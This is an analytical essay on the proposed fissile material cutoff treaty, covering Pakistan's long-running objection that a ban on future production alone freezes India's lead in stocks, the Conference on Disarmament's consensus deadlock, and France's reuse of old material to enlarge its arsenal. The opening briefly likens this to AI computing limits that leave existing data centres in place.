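# Production cutoffs that leave existing stockpiles alone: Pakistan's objection and its parallel in limits on AI computing

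## What a ban on producing fissile material would cover

A fissile material cutoff treaty is a proposed agreement under which states would stop making plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) for nuclear weapons. Governments have discussed it since 1993, mostly at the Conference on Disarmament (CD), a negotiating body of 65 states in Geneva, but have not yet negotiated a text. In the version that most nuclear-armed states prefer, production for weapons would end on a set date and each state would keep what it had already made. Pakistan objects that this would keep states that have large stocks permanently ahead, and since 2009 it has used the CD's rules to prevent negotiations from starting. Much the same objection applies, at least on its face, to proposals that would limit AI computing by restricting new chips or training runs while letting owners keep their existing data centres and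 finished AI systems.

### Plutonium and highly enriched uranium

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is material that can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. *Fissile Material Negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament* (2009), a briefing paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, gives the usual definitions. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form of uranium that can sustain such a reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with a share above 20% counts as highly enriched, and weapon-grade uranium contains more than 90%.

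Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Weapon designers prefer plutonium-239, but the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the more of that isotope turns into heavier ones. Weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90% plutonium-239, while the plutonium in a power station's spent fuel, called reactor-grade, is 50 to 60%. UNIDIR considers practically any mixture of plutonium isotopes usable in weapons, including the reactor-grade plutonium that specialists once thought useless for them, so a treaty that ignored civil plutonium would ignore a possible source of warheads.

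Making fissile material is the hard step towards a weapon. The two uranium isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a mass difference of about 1%. Plutonium requires a reactor and then a reprocessing plant, where operators extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes need large, expensive sites, which are hard to hide. *Playing the Nuclear Game*, a 2010 paper by the physicists Mian and Nayyar, cites satellite images from late 2006 that showed Pakistan working on two new reprocessing plants. The practical case for aiming a treaty at production is that inspectors can watch a limited number of plants. Counting the material inside finished warheads would mean opening the most secret part of an arsenal, and UNIDIR expected the nuclear-armed states to reject such inspections as too intrusive.

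States also make HEU and plutonium for purposes other than bombs, and the treaty would let them go on doing so under safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection, usually by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. Sorting the material by age and purpose, roughly as UNIDIR does, gives this:

| Material | Treatment under a production-only treaty |
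|---|---|
| New material for weapons | Banned |
| New material for power stations, research reactors or naval fuel | Legal, with checks against diversion |
| Old material in warheads, or in reserve for them | Untouched |
| Old material that a state has declared surplus to its weapons needs | Undecided; UNIDIR expected a rule against returning it to weapons |

A ban that exempts naval fuel would let India keep making HEU for its submarine reactors. States also disagree about how to define fissile material. A US proposal covers all HEU and nearly all plutonium, while a Russian one covers only weapon-grade material, which would exclude reactor-grade plutonium.

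### Stocks, flows and warhead-equivalents

A production cutoff ends the flow of new fissile material for weapons, meaning the amount a state adds each year, but does not reduce its stock, the amount it already holds. Mian and Nayyar estimate that India had about 700 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium by 2009 and was producing about 30 kilograms a year. A cutoff in that year would have stopped the annual production but left India with the 700 kilograms, equal to about 23 years' output at that rate.

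The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025. According to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, about 1,100 tonnes of the HEU are in weapons or available for them. Only about 140 tonnes of the plutonium are, since most of the rest came from civil programmes or is covered by a promise not to use it in weapons.

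A warhead takes less plutonium than HEU, so analysts convert stocks of both into warhead-equivalents by dividing each quantity by an assumed amount per warhead. Mian and Nayyar assume 25 kilograms of HEU, 5 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium or 10 kilograms of reactor-grade plutonium. On those figures, India's 700 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium come to 140 warhead-equivalents and its yearly output to six. They put Pakistan's 2009 stock at about two tonnes of HEU and 100 kilograms of plutonium, which comes to 100 warhead-equivalents, 80 from HEU and 20 from plutonium.

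These numbers are rough estimates of how many warheads the material could make, not how many exist. The 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of plutonium in IPFM's estimate would convert to some 72,000 warheads, several times the number that exist. Governments keep the real quantities secret, and a state with more advanced designs can make more warheads from the same material. Some of the error cancels when two plutonium stocks are compared, because if 5 kilograms per warhead is too high, it is too high for both. It does not cancel between a state that relies on plutonium and one that relies on HEU, as India and Pakistan respectively did in 2009. If the HEU assumption were halved, Pakistan's 80 would become 160 while India's 140 would not change. Whether India's reactor-grade plutonium is counted makes an even bigger difference.

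### From Clinton's speech to the Shannon mandate

The idea of a production ban goes back to the early Cold War, but the present proposal dates from 27 September 1993. US President Clinton (1993), in *Remarks to the 48th Session of the United Nations General Assembly*, warned that growing stockpiles of plutonium and HEU were raising the danger of nuclear terrorism, and he promised to press for an agreement to "ban production of these materials for weapons forever". A White House fact sheet issued the same day, *Nonproliferation And Export Control Policy* (1993), proposed a convention against producing HEU or plutonium for nuclear explosives or outside international safeguards. The fact sheet dealt with existing material separately, and from the start this was a matter for national policy and bilateral deals. For example, the United States would open its own surplus to IAEA inspection and try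 to buy HEU from the former Soviet Union for use as reactor fuel.

In resolution 48/75 L of 16 December, the UN General Assembly (1993) recommended negotiating a treaty to end the making of fissile material for nuclear explosives. It wanted the treaty to be multilateral and "non-discriminatory", with effective international verification. States have repeated or disputed those terms in every later mandate.

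The term "non-discriminatory" has caused the most trouble. UNIDIR takes it to mean one set of rules for everybody, unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to its other members. A ban on production alone easily meets that definition. In 1999 the arms-control analyst Tariq Rauf suggested a second possible meaning, that the treaty should not disadvantage any of the states that have nuclear weapons. A ban on production alone fits this meaning poorly, because most of the NPT's five nuclear-armed states already had enough material or too much, while India and Pakistan apparently wanted to go on producing it. In *Fissile Material Treaty*, the only good way Rauf found to reconcile the two meanings was to treat all eight states that then held unsafeguarded material alike. He thought this required accounting for their existing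 stocks, except for material in warheads or already prepared for use in them.

In January 1994 the CD appointed the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon as special coordinator, to find terms that its members could accept. He delivered them on 24 March 1995 in *Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995). The mandate in the report has three short numbered paragraphs, which set up an ad hoc (temporary) committee and direct it to negotiate the treaty, described in the General Assembly's words. They contain nothing about existing material.

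Shannon then described the dispute over stocks that arose in his consultations. Some delegations thought the mandate allowed the committee to consider only future production. Others thought it allowed consideration "not only of future but also of past production", and still others wanted to discuss how states manage the material. He reported that they agreed the mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" these issues once the committee met.

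That is the entire provision on stocks, and it does not contain the word "stocks". Any state may raise past production, but no state has to agree to limit it, or even to reach a result on it. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states and India, which wanted stocks left out, could accept the wording because they expected to refuse limits on stocks later. Pakistan, Egypt and others who wanted stocks included could accept it because the question stayed open. Rauf concluded that the key differences "were fudged", which seems fair, though without that ambiguity there would probably have been no mandate.

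### How one state can stop the talks

Under rule 18, the Conference on Disarmament (2003) "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". Two UN disarmament officials, Ebo and Prizeman (2026), explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that in UN practice, consensus exists when no state formally objects. A government that dislikes a decision can let it pass in silence, but a single formal objection stops it.

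The consensus rule is powerful because it covers procedure as well as treaties. Rule 28 requires the CD to establish a new programme of work at the start of each annual session, so a committee that met last year does not automatically meet again. An objector can therefore block work every year without opposing the treaty itself. Under rule 47, the CD can amend its rules only by consensus, so the objector can also block any attempt to remove the veto.

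Neither of the treaty's two apparent breakthroughs led to an agreement. After Shannon's report the talks stalled for three years, because many non-nuclear states wanted a timetable for nuclear disarmament in return and the five nuclear-weapon states refused. Then India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and the UN Security Council called on both to stop producing fissile material. On 11 August the Conference on Disarmament (CD) set up the committee that Shannon had proposed. Pakistan agreed under US pressure but insisted that it would raise the issue of unequal stockpiles. The committee had three weeks before the session closed on 9 September (Johnson 1998, *FMT*). It did not resume in 1999 because the CD could not agree on a programme of work.

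In the decade that followed, China and the United States held up the talks more than Pakistan did. China would not accept talks on fissile material without talks on preventing an arms race in outer space, which the United States refused. The United States then turned against the Shannon mandate's requirement for verification, and in 2006 it proposed a draft treaty with no provision for it.

The second breakthrough came on 29 May 2009. Algeria's ambassador, Idriss Jazairy, put forward a programme of work on his last day as the CD's president, and nobody objected. The programme created four working groups, one of them to negotiate a fissile material treaty on Shannon's terms. The CD then had to appoint chairs and settle a timetable. Pakistan demanded balanced time for all four groups and a fair geographical spread of chairs, and China, Egypt and Iran also voiced concerns. The programme lapsed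 at the end of the year, and the group on fissile material never met. Compromise proposals in 2010, 2012 and 2013 also failed. UNIDIR's *Negotiation of a Ban on the Production of Fissile Material* (2013) partly blames the way the CD applied its consensus rule, treating the choice of chairs as though it mattered as much as the programme when it could have left such matters to the president.

It is hard to tell from the outside how isolated Pakistan is in its objection. Ebo and Prizeman point out that other states can "hide behind" the one delegation that objects, and there are signs of this here. Mian and Nayyar quote Benjamin Netanyahu telling Clinton in 1999 that Israel would never sign the treaty. When the General Assembly voted in December 2012 to set up an expert group on the subject, Pakistan cast the only vote against, but 20 states abstained, including China, Iran and Israel. If Pakistan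 dropped its objection, another state might have to object openly.

States can bypass the Conference on Disarmament. When it could not adopt the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. India voted against it, and neither India nor Pakistan signed. A fissile material treaty adopted the same way could lack the signatures of the states still producing the material, which would make it nearly useless as a production ban.

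Pakistan took over the presidency of the Conference on Disarmament in August 2026 for the last part of the year's session, according to Arab News' *Pakistan assumes presidency of UN conference to prevent nuclear wars, space weaponization* (2026). The post rotates through the members in English alphabetical order. The subjects listed for discussion included the cutoff treaty, outer space and military uses of AI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan steps into Global Security Spotlight with UN Disarmament Presidency*.

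### Who has stopped and who still produces

Clinton (1996) told the General Assembly that four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states had already halted production for weapons. IPFM gave the current list of producers in June 2026. Together they give this picture:

- The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom have stopped and have said so publicly.
- China has made no such declaration. Rauf mentioned unconfirmed reports of a halt in 1999, and IPFM does not list China among current producers.
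- India produces plutonium for weapons, besides the HEU for its submarines.
- Pakistan produces both plutonium and HEU for weapons.
- Israel, IPFM believes, produces plutonium.
- North Korea is able to produce both materials.

A cutoff treaty would therefore require very different things of its members. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom would make their voluntary halt legally binding. That is a real concession, since a government can revoke a moratorium whenever it likes, but it would not close any working plants. India, Pakistan and Israel would have to stop current production. Rauf thought in 1999 that Washington wanted the treaty in large part to "capture" those three states at their existing levels while the nuclear-weapon states kept what they had.

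## Pakistan's case against a ban on future production only

Pakistan's complaint, aimed above all at India's lead, has changed little since the early 1990s, but its terms for taking part have changed a good deal. In 1998 and again in 2009, it agreed to start talks and raise the question of stocks during them. Since 2010 it has refused to let talks start.

### From raising the issue to blocking the talks

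Pakistan supported the General Assembly's 1993 resolution, which mentions only production. Mian and Nayyar recount that it then held up talks at the Conference on Disarmament by arguing over scope, insisting that the mandate itself include limits on existing stockpiles. Shannon's formula formally settled that argument by leaving every state free to raise the matter, but talks still did not start. In *Pakistan Supports Cutoff Talks At Opening of Third CD Session*, Boese (1998) called India and Pakistan the principal holdouts of the next three years, though many other states were also demanding a disarmament timetable.

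Pakistan changed course after it and India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. On 30 July its ambassador to the CD, Munir Akram, announced in *Ambassador Munir Akram's statement in the Conference on Disarmament* (1998) that Pakistan would support a negotiating committee on Shannon's terms and use it to "seek a solution to the problem of unequal stockpiles". He said that India and Pakistan could now deter each other, but that a wide disparity in fissile material could upset that balance. He thought the disparity would matter more if India bought Russian S-300 missile defences, and he warned that India's growing lead in conventional arms would make Pakistan rely more on its nuclear weapons. A fissile material treaty could address only the disparity in fissile material.

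On 11 August, the day the CD set up the committee, Munir Akram put the point more sharply, saying "We cannot therefore agree to freeze inequality". He argued that because India had just declared itself a nuclear-weapon state and said it would deploy weapons, Pakistan had to presume that India would turn its material into warheads, and any calculation of the balance had to count both the material and the warheads. He also objected to the word "cut-off", because it implied "only a halt in future production", and proposed the name "fissile material treaty", or FMT. Some governments and independent analysts adopted the new name, and a speaker's choice of initials often suggests their view on stocks.

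According to the Arms Control Association's *CD Convenes Committee to Work on Fissile Cutoff*, India took the opposite position on the same day, maintaining that the treaty's purpose was to ban future production, and the five NPT nuclear-weapon states shared this view. By March 1999, the committee was defunct and Pakistan was telling the CD that the two positions were "contradictory and incompatible", according to the United Nations (1999).

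Some officials in Islamabad seem to have been less worried. In October 1998, two months after Akram's speech, a newspaper quoted the foreign minister, Sartaj Aziz, as saying that signing a cutoff treaty would do no harm at that stage. Scientists had told the government that Pakistan had enough enriched material to keep the balance with India. Mian and Nayyar, who cite the remark, infer that policymakers then thought their stock sufficient. This is a single newspaper report, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that any unequal freeze would endanger Pakistan.

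In March 2006 Pakistan wanted the CD to deal with existing stocks "upfront", according to UN Geneva (2006). On 16 May its ambassador, Masood Khan, told the CD that the treaty must cover past, present and future production, both regionally and worldwide (UN Geneva, *Conference on Disarmament Starts Thematic Debate*, 2006). His full speech, which Mian and Nayyar quote, proposed a schedule for states to move their stocks into civilian use under safeguards, beginning with those that had the most, until the unsafeguarded stocks were "equalized at the lowest level possible". Taken literally, this would have required states with hundreds of tonnes to come down to the level of states with two or three.

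Khan also ruled out a moratorium outside the treaty, because it would freeze existing advantages and nobody could verify it. Weeks earlier, Jahangir Karamat, Pakistan's ambassador in Washington and a former army chief, had said that Pakistan would be "very happy" to join a bilateral moratorium on production or testing if the United States could arrange one. Karamat may have been speaking loosely, or the government may not have made up its mind. The United States tabled a draft treaty that month that left existing stocks alone (UN Geneva, *United States tables draft fissile material cut treaty*, 2006). In October Khan told the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that changes in fissile material production in the region could affect Pakistan's position, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. He was evidently referring to the civil nuclear deal that the United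 States and India were then pursuing, though he did not name it.

Pakistan nevertheless let the CD adopt the May 2009 programme of work, which provided for negotiations on Shannon's terms. After months of dispute over chairs and timetables, it refused outright in January 2010 to start them. Its ambassador by then, Zamir Akram (not Munir Akram), said that Pakistan could not accept the start of negotiations "in the foreseeable future", according to IPFM's *Pakistan has blocked the start of talks* (2010). The National Command Authority, which runs Pakistan's nuclear weapons, had already announced that the country's position would depend on "its national security interests and the objectives of strategic stability in South Asia". The ambassador said that a treaty on future production alone would leave the imbalance with India "frozen forever", according to the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder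 (2010).

It is not obvious what had changed in those eight months. The terms for negotiation were the same, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) had already exempted India from its trade restrictions in 2008, so the NSG waiver alone cannot explain why Pakistan agreed in 2009 and refused in 2010. On 18 February 2010 Zamir Akram told the CD that Pakistan had agreed in the hope that the new Obama administration would address some of its concerns, and had concluded that it would not. He reminded the other delegates that the CD did not operate in a vacuum, according to UN Geneva (2010), and declared Pakistan ready to "stand in splendid isolation if we have to". In a confidential cable of 24 February, which Dawn published as *Prospects for Launching FMCT Negotiations at the 2010 Conference on Disarmament* (2010), US diplomats in Geneva presumed a similar motive, attributing the refusal to Pakistan's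 sense of vulnerability and its grievance over India's preferential treatment.

Mian and Nayyar offer a less flattering explanation. Pakistan was building two more plutonium reactors and new reprocessing plants, and the army officers in charge of the programme were reluctant to see them idle. If talks began and went well, other governments might press for a halt to production during the negotiations. The investment would then be wasted, because the plants were of little use for civilian power. Blocking the talks also preserved Pakistan's hope of a civil nuclear deal like India's. The United States Institute of Peace's *Bleak Outlook for 2011 Conference on Disarmament* (2011) similarly judged that Pakistan's best outcome was to delay any ban for as long as possible. None of this shows that Pakistan's stated fears are insincere, since a government could block talks either because it feared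 falling behind or because it wanted to finish its reactors.

In an October 2011 interview with Arms Control Today, Zamir Akram was still arguing that Pakistan lagged behind India. In June 2014 he formally stated that Pakistan would not join a consensus to start negotiations "unless the existing stocks are explicitly included in the mandate", and he wanted this done "upfront without any ambiguity", as IPFM reported. The Shannon mandate had been acceptable in 1995 because it was ambiguous, so Pakistan was in effect asking for a different mandate. It circulated its own scheme for covering stocks in 2015. The following year Pakistan told the First Committee that "creative drafting" could not remove the disagreement, and it refused to accept any conclusions from the expert group that the General Assembly had set up despite Pakistan's vote against it.

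In 2009 Pakistan accepted both the Shannon mandate and the CD's programme of work, but in March 2024 it declared the mandate no longer valid. The General Assembly passes a resolution on the CD's report each year, and since 2011 one paragraph has asked the CD to bear the 2009 programme in mind. Pakistan had always voiced reservations and then joined the consensus. In 2025 it took that paragraph to a vote and voted against it, while supporting the resolution as a whole. It explained that the mandate "has outlived its utility" and that the 2009 programme could not be the basis of any future work.

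Pakistan had objected to the 2025 text. As president of the CD from 17 August 2026, it had to steer the negotiations on the next annual report and the accompanying resolution, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan takes helm at UN disarmament body* (2026). The role did not allow it to overrule other members. At the UN in October, Pakistan urged action to prevent a regional arms race, called for talks on Kashmir and pledged to maintain the defence capabilities it considers necessary, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan urges UN to halt arms race, calls for Kashmir talks* (2026).

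### The argument in five premises

Over these three decades the speeches have varied in tone and in how much they demand, but one argument runs through them. It has five premises:

1. A ban on future production leaves each state the stocks it already has.
2. States can turn those stocks into new weapons after the ban takes effect.
3. India's stock is larger than Pakistan's.
4. A fixed gap in India's favour would harm Pakistan's security.
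5. The states proposing the ban have already stopped producing, so they would give up nothing.

The first premise is true by definition of a production-only treaty, and supporters of such a treaty say so openly. In the 2006 debate, Russia agreed with France that stocks should be left out, saying that covering them would require cumbersome verification at an unacceptable cost.

Part of the dispute is about whether a production cutoff would cap nuclear weapons. France argued that it would freeze the maximum quantity of nuclear material in the world. A Pakistani delegate later rejected the claim that the treaty would cap weapons. According to Dawn, the delegate said that existing stockpiles, together with continued unsafeguarded production for other purposes, were a "ready reserve" for more weapons. Both arguments can be right, because a limit on material eventually limits warheads, but a state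 with unused material may be a long way from that limit.

The third premise rests on estimates, which depend heavily on which of India's materials one counts. The fourth, that a lasting gap is dangerous, is a judgement about deterrence. Pakistan's ambassadors treat it as obvious, but a state can deter a better-armed rival if enough of its weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. On that view, Pakistan needs some minimum number, and India's lead matters only to the extent that it raises that minimum, for example by making a successful first strike or a working missile defence more likely. Munir Akram made this kind of argument when he referred to the S-300. Aziz's remark suggests instead that a fixed amount is enough and that Pakistan had already reached it.

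The argument also has an unstated sixth premise, that Pakistan would do better without the treaty. The four premises about India show at most that a freeze would leave Pakistan behind, not that it would be further behind than after ten more years of production by both countries. If India would otherwise increase its lead, the freeze would be the better of two bad outcomes for Pakistan.

### Unequal cost and permanent disadvantage

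The first four premises support a complaint about security, that the treaty would put Pakistan at a permanent disadvantage to India. The first and fifth together support a complaint about fairness, that some states would have to close working plants while others gave up nothing. Pakistan usually makes both complaints together. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva*, Ahmad (2025) told the First Committee in consecutive sentences that a production-only treaty would "perpetuate existing asymmetries" and that such proposals were "cost-free" for those who made them.

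Either complaint can hold without the other. Suppose India has enough material for 140 warheads and Pakistan enough for 100, and each makes enough for six more a year. A ban would restrict them equally, since each would give up six warheads' worth a year, but it would make the gap of 40 permanent. Now suppose both have enough for 100, and a third state, which has enough for 5,000 and closed its plants decades ago, writes the ban. Neither rival would fall behind the other, so Pakistan would have no new reason to fear India, yet only India and Pakistan would have to stop producing.

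The complaints about a free ride and about India's lead also concern different countries. India would have to close working plants just as Pakistan would, so the free-ride charge applies only to the four states that have already declared a halt. The two complaints therefore need different remedies. If Washington and Moscow put half their stocks under safeguards, the treaty would require them to give something up, but India's lead over Pakistan would not change. If India alone put its power-reactor plutonium under safeguards, Pakistan might be safer, but Washington would still give up almost nothing.

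Pakistani speeches have given inconsistent figures for existing stocks. Ahmad complained of "several metric tonnes" that could make thousands of weapons, and later in the same session Pakistan spoke of "thousands of tons". Several tonnes is roughly what South Asia holds, and would make hundreds of warheads, or perhaps a thousand. Thousands of tonnes is more than the world total, which IPFM estimates at about 1,800 tonnes, including civil material.

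Pakistani diplomats have long made this fairness complaint, and not only about this treaty. When other governments penalised India and Pakistan alike for their 1998 nuclear tests, Munir Akram objected that "equal" treatment had had an unequal impact because it hurt Pakistan much more. Pakistan similarly objects that the cutoff would apply one rule to everybody with very different consequences. In 2024 the deputy ambassador Usman Jadoon told the First Committee that the treaty's backers no longer needed to produce fissile material because they had already amassed tonnes of excess, according to *Pakistan rejects as ‘flawed’ proposed treaty banning production of fissile material* by the state news agency, the Associated Press of Pakistan (APP). A year later he called the idea one of several "selective, cost-free proposals", according to APP's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory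 waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*.

"Cost-free" is a slight exaggeration. The four states would lose the right to resume production, though that right is worth little to a state with far more material than it can use. A treaty with verification would also require them to admit inspectors, whereas Sweden pointed out in 2006 that nobody could effectively verify their moratoria. The American draft of 2006, however, had no provision for verification.

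Pakistan's suggestion about motives is weaker. Pakistan says the treaty's main advocates are the few states that would give up nothing under it. But Japan, Canada, Norway, Poland and South Korea all pressed for immediate negotiations in the 2006 debate, and none of them has a weapons stock to protect. The ban would also require little of them, since as non-nuclear members of the NPT they had already promised not to make nuclear weapons, but their motive is that they want fewer warheads in the world.

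Unfairness alone is a poor reason to refuse a treaty, because one that asks little of the United States may still leave Pakistan better off than no treaty. The natural response to an unfair treaty is to ask for compensation, such as cuts in the largest stockpiles or access to civil nuclear trade. Only the security objection, if its premises hold, would justify refusing any production-only treaty, whatever other states offered.

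### Who shares the complaint

Munir Akram claimed in 1998 that the "vast majority" of the CD's members wanted the treaty to cover stocks, and that only a few states, including the five NPT nuclear-weapon states and India, did not. Akram was an interested party, but support was certainly wide. In 2010 Mian and Nayyar listed the Group of 21, the CD's caucus of mostly non-aligned states, along with Brazil, Japan and New Zealand, as having raised the issue. India also belongs to the Group of 21, so the caucus was never unanimous. When Pakistan refused to start talks in January 2010, several governments that sided with Washington still thought its complaint had merit, according to Business Recorder.

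Most of these governments want the treaty to cover stocks because they want it to promote disarmament, and a treaty that leaves the largest arsenals with all their material does little for that. They care little whether India is ahead of Pakistan, and they generally don't think the issue justifies refusing to talk. In February 2010 Morocco and Ireland asked for the treaty to include stocks and, in the same debate, supported the 2009 programme of work that Pakistan was blocking, according to a leaked American cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2010). Chile had suggested in 2006 that inspectors begin with production and extend their work to stockpiles later.

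In March 2010 Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, North Korea, Sri Lanka and Syria joined Pakistan in calling for a more "balanced" programme, and China did not endorse the proposed plan. But the six states mainly wanted to give nuclear disarmament more weight, an old demand of the non-aligned states. Meeting that demand would not by itself settle the question of existing stocks.

### Who is to blame for the deadlock

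The usual reply to Pakistan is that it could raise the issue of existing stocks in the talks it is blocking. The Shannon mandate explicitly allows this, and starting a negotiation does not commit anyone to the result. In February 2010 the CD's secretary-general, Sergei Ordzhonikidze, told delegations that a programme of work is "just a piece of paper" and would not harm any country's strategic security, as Reaching Critical Will's *Enhancing collective security through action* (2010) reported. Turkey had made the point more mildly in 2006, saying that scope needed discussion but was not a precondition for talks. Spain objected to anyone holding the treaty "hostage" to other disarmament issues. India has called for immediate negotiations under the Shannon mandate, and the United Kingdom (2025) wants them to begin at once in the CD.

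Pakistan answers that the right to raise existing stocks in negotiations is of little use, because the nuclear-weapon states and India have said since 1998 that they will not include them in the treaty. Pakistan tried negotiating under the Shannon mandate that year without result. Its veto over a final text also might not hold, since the General Assembly could adopt the treaty by vote, as it did the test ban.

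Those are reasons to expect little from the talks, but not strong reasons to fear them, because Pakistan could still refuse to sign. The main risk, which Mian and Nayyar identified, is that Pakistan would be pressed to suspend production during the negotiations. The condition Pakistan has set since 2014 also has the same fault that it finds in its opponents' position, since it asks them to concede the main point before talks begin. To get around this, Mian and Nayyar proposed that states that want stocks covered promise Pakistan in advance to insist on it jointly in the talks. This would have asked little of those states, and it would have shown whether Pakistan's objection was really to the mandate.

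Pakistan also denies causing the CD's paralysis. The CD has four core issues: fissile material, nuclear disarmament, an arms race in outer space, and guarantees that nuclear-armed states will not attack states without nuclear weapons. According to Dawn, Zamir Akram told the First Committee that there was no consensus on negotiating the last three either, and he called the complaints about the CD's failure a "contrived lament". In a similar speech reported by Aaj News, he reasoned that somebody must be blocking those items too. Pakistan (2025) still holds that the CD's procedures are sound and blames mistrust and renewed arms races among states.

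He had a point about the CD as a whole. China and the United States did more than Pakistan to block its work in the ten years before 2009, and if Pakistan gave way now, the other three subjects would be no nearer to a treaty. On the cutoff itself, American diplomats called Pakistan the "sole obstacle" in 2010, which was accurate about open objections but probably too generous to governments that kept quiet. Pakistan now argues that the CD does better without the 2009 programme, and cites the CD's work in 2018, 2022 and 2025 under a broader agenda. Those years produced discussions, but no negotiations on fissile material or on any of the subjects Pakistan would prefer.

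## Making new warheads from old material

Pakistan's second premise is that a state can keep adding warheads after it stops producing fissile material. The clearest evidence is France's 2026 decision to enlarge its arsenal, thirty years after it closed its last plant producing fissile material for weapons. The French government says material from old warheads will be enough.

### How states reuse a warhead's material

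Fissile material lasts far longer than the weapons that contain it. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has a much longer one, while missiles and electronics wear out within decades. A state can therefore dismantle a retired warhead, store its plutonium and HEU, and later use them in a warhead of a different design.

In France the warheads belong to the atomic energy commission, the CEA, not to the armed forces. CEA staff take retired naval warheads apart at the Île Longue submarine base and air-launched ones at Valduc, in Burgundy, both military sites, according to the record of a hearing at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The CEA's own centres then dismantle the components. The CEA division that does this work also supplies plutonium, HEU and tritium for weapons, its representatives told the Assemblée nationale in 2021.

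A state can store material for a long time and does not have to melt it down. The United States has declared 49.4 tonnes of its plutonium unavailable for weapons, and most of that is still in the form of weapon components, according to IPFM. Inspectors at enrichment and reprocessing plants would not see a state reuse such material.

### France's decision to build more

France stopped large-scale production of plutonium for weapons in 1992 and production of HEU at the end of June 1996, according to IPFM's *Countries*, a set of national profiles. It then dismantled its plants. At the Pierrelatte enrichment plant, workers removed and crushed 4,000 diffusers, the units that separated the uranium isotopes. France has no military production plant to restart, so it is a good test of what a state can do with old material alone.

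French officials have long presented the halt as a limit on the arsenal itself. The CEA's display panels about the nuclear test ban still describe the closures as freezing the quantity of nuclear arsenals and the test ban as freezing their quality (CEA, 2026). On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced at Île Longue that he had ordered an increase in the number of French warheads. He did not say how large it would be, and he said that France would stop publishing figures for its arsenal (Flatoff, 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*).

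This is the first increase since 1992, when France began reducing its stockpile from more than 540 warheads to about 290, according to *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. President Sarkozy promised in 2008 to keep fewer than 300, and Macron confirmed that ceiling in 2020. The researcher Emmanuelle Maitre told French deputies that the government justified the change by the need to deter several adversaries at once and to allow for adversaries' better defences, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 43* (2026). Munir Akram had a similar worry about Indian missile defences in 1998. In both cases, other states' actions could make a stockpile that had seemed sufficient too small.

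Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, then told the newspaper *Le Dauphiné Libéré* that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and that this stock was "fully sufficient" for the new ones, according to IPFM's *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials*. A minister defending a new policy would be likely to say so, and people outside the government don't know how large the increase will be, so they can't compare it with the stock. Independent estimates support her on plutonium but are less clear on HEU.

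### What France's stock could make

IPFM estimates that France produced about 7 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium and used about one tonne in nuclear tests, which leaves 6 tonnes, give or take one. At Mian and Nayyar's figure of 5 kilograms per warhead, that is enough for 1,200 warheads, about four times the present arsenal. The uncertainty in the stock alone gives a range of 1,000 to 1,400. IPFM estimates that 300 French warheads contain about 1.2 tonnes, or 4 kilograms each, which would raise the total to 1,500. On any of these assumptions, most of France's military plutonium is outside its current warheads.

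HEU could be the tighter limit. IPFM estimates that France's military stock is about 25 ± 6 tonnes and that 300 warheads contain about 5 tonnes. But IPFM's experts also note a much lower estimate in their appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A 2014 analysis found evidence that Pierrelatte may have run for less time and at a lower capacity than experts had assumed, which would put the stock between 6 ± 2 and 10 ± 2 tonnes.

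French warheads appear to contain both plutonium and HEU, so adding the totals for the two materials would overstate how many warheads France could make. If each warhead takes about 17 kilograms of HEU, as IPFM's figures imply, 10 tonnes would be enough for 600 warheads and 6 tonnes for 360. The 6-tonne figure is hard to reconcile with the more than 540 warheads France once had, which at that rate would have contained at least 9 tonnes, though older designs may have used less. IPFM's conclusion that France can at least double its arsenal seems reasonable. The figure of 1,200 is better read as the most its plutonium would allow than as a number France could reach.

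The CEA's claim about a freeze is therefore true of France's material but not of its warheads, because France has enough material for far more warheads than it has now. It has this surplus because it halved its arsenal and kept the material. A state that had put nearly all its material into warheads would have little left to make more.

### The other nuclear-weapon states

Kristensen and Korda's chapter and IPFM's appendix to it also give estimates for the other four nuclear-weapon states. The table below shows how many warheads each state's plutonium could make at 5 kilograms per warhead, beside the number in its military stockpile in January 2026. According to the chapter, Russia and the United States together hold 83% of the world's 9,745 stockpiled warheads, and the American figure is that combined total minus Russia's warheads. The British figure is the one Flatoff cites.

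| State | Plutonium in or available for weapons, start of 2025 (tonnes) | Warhead-equivalents | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 88 | 17,600 | about 4,400 |
| United States | 38.4 | 7,680 | about 3,700 |
| France | 6 | 1,200 | about 290 |
| Britain | 3.2 | 640 | about 225 |
| China | 2.9 | 580 | about 620 |

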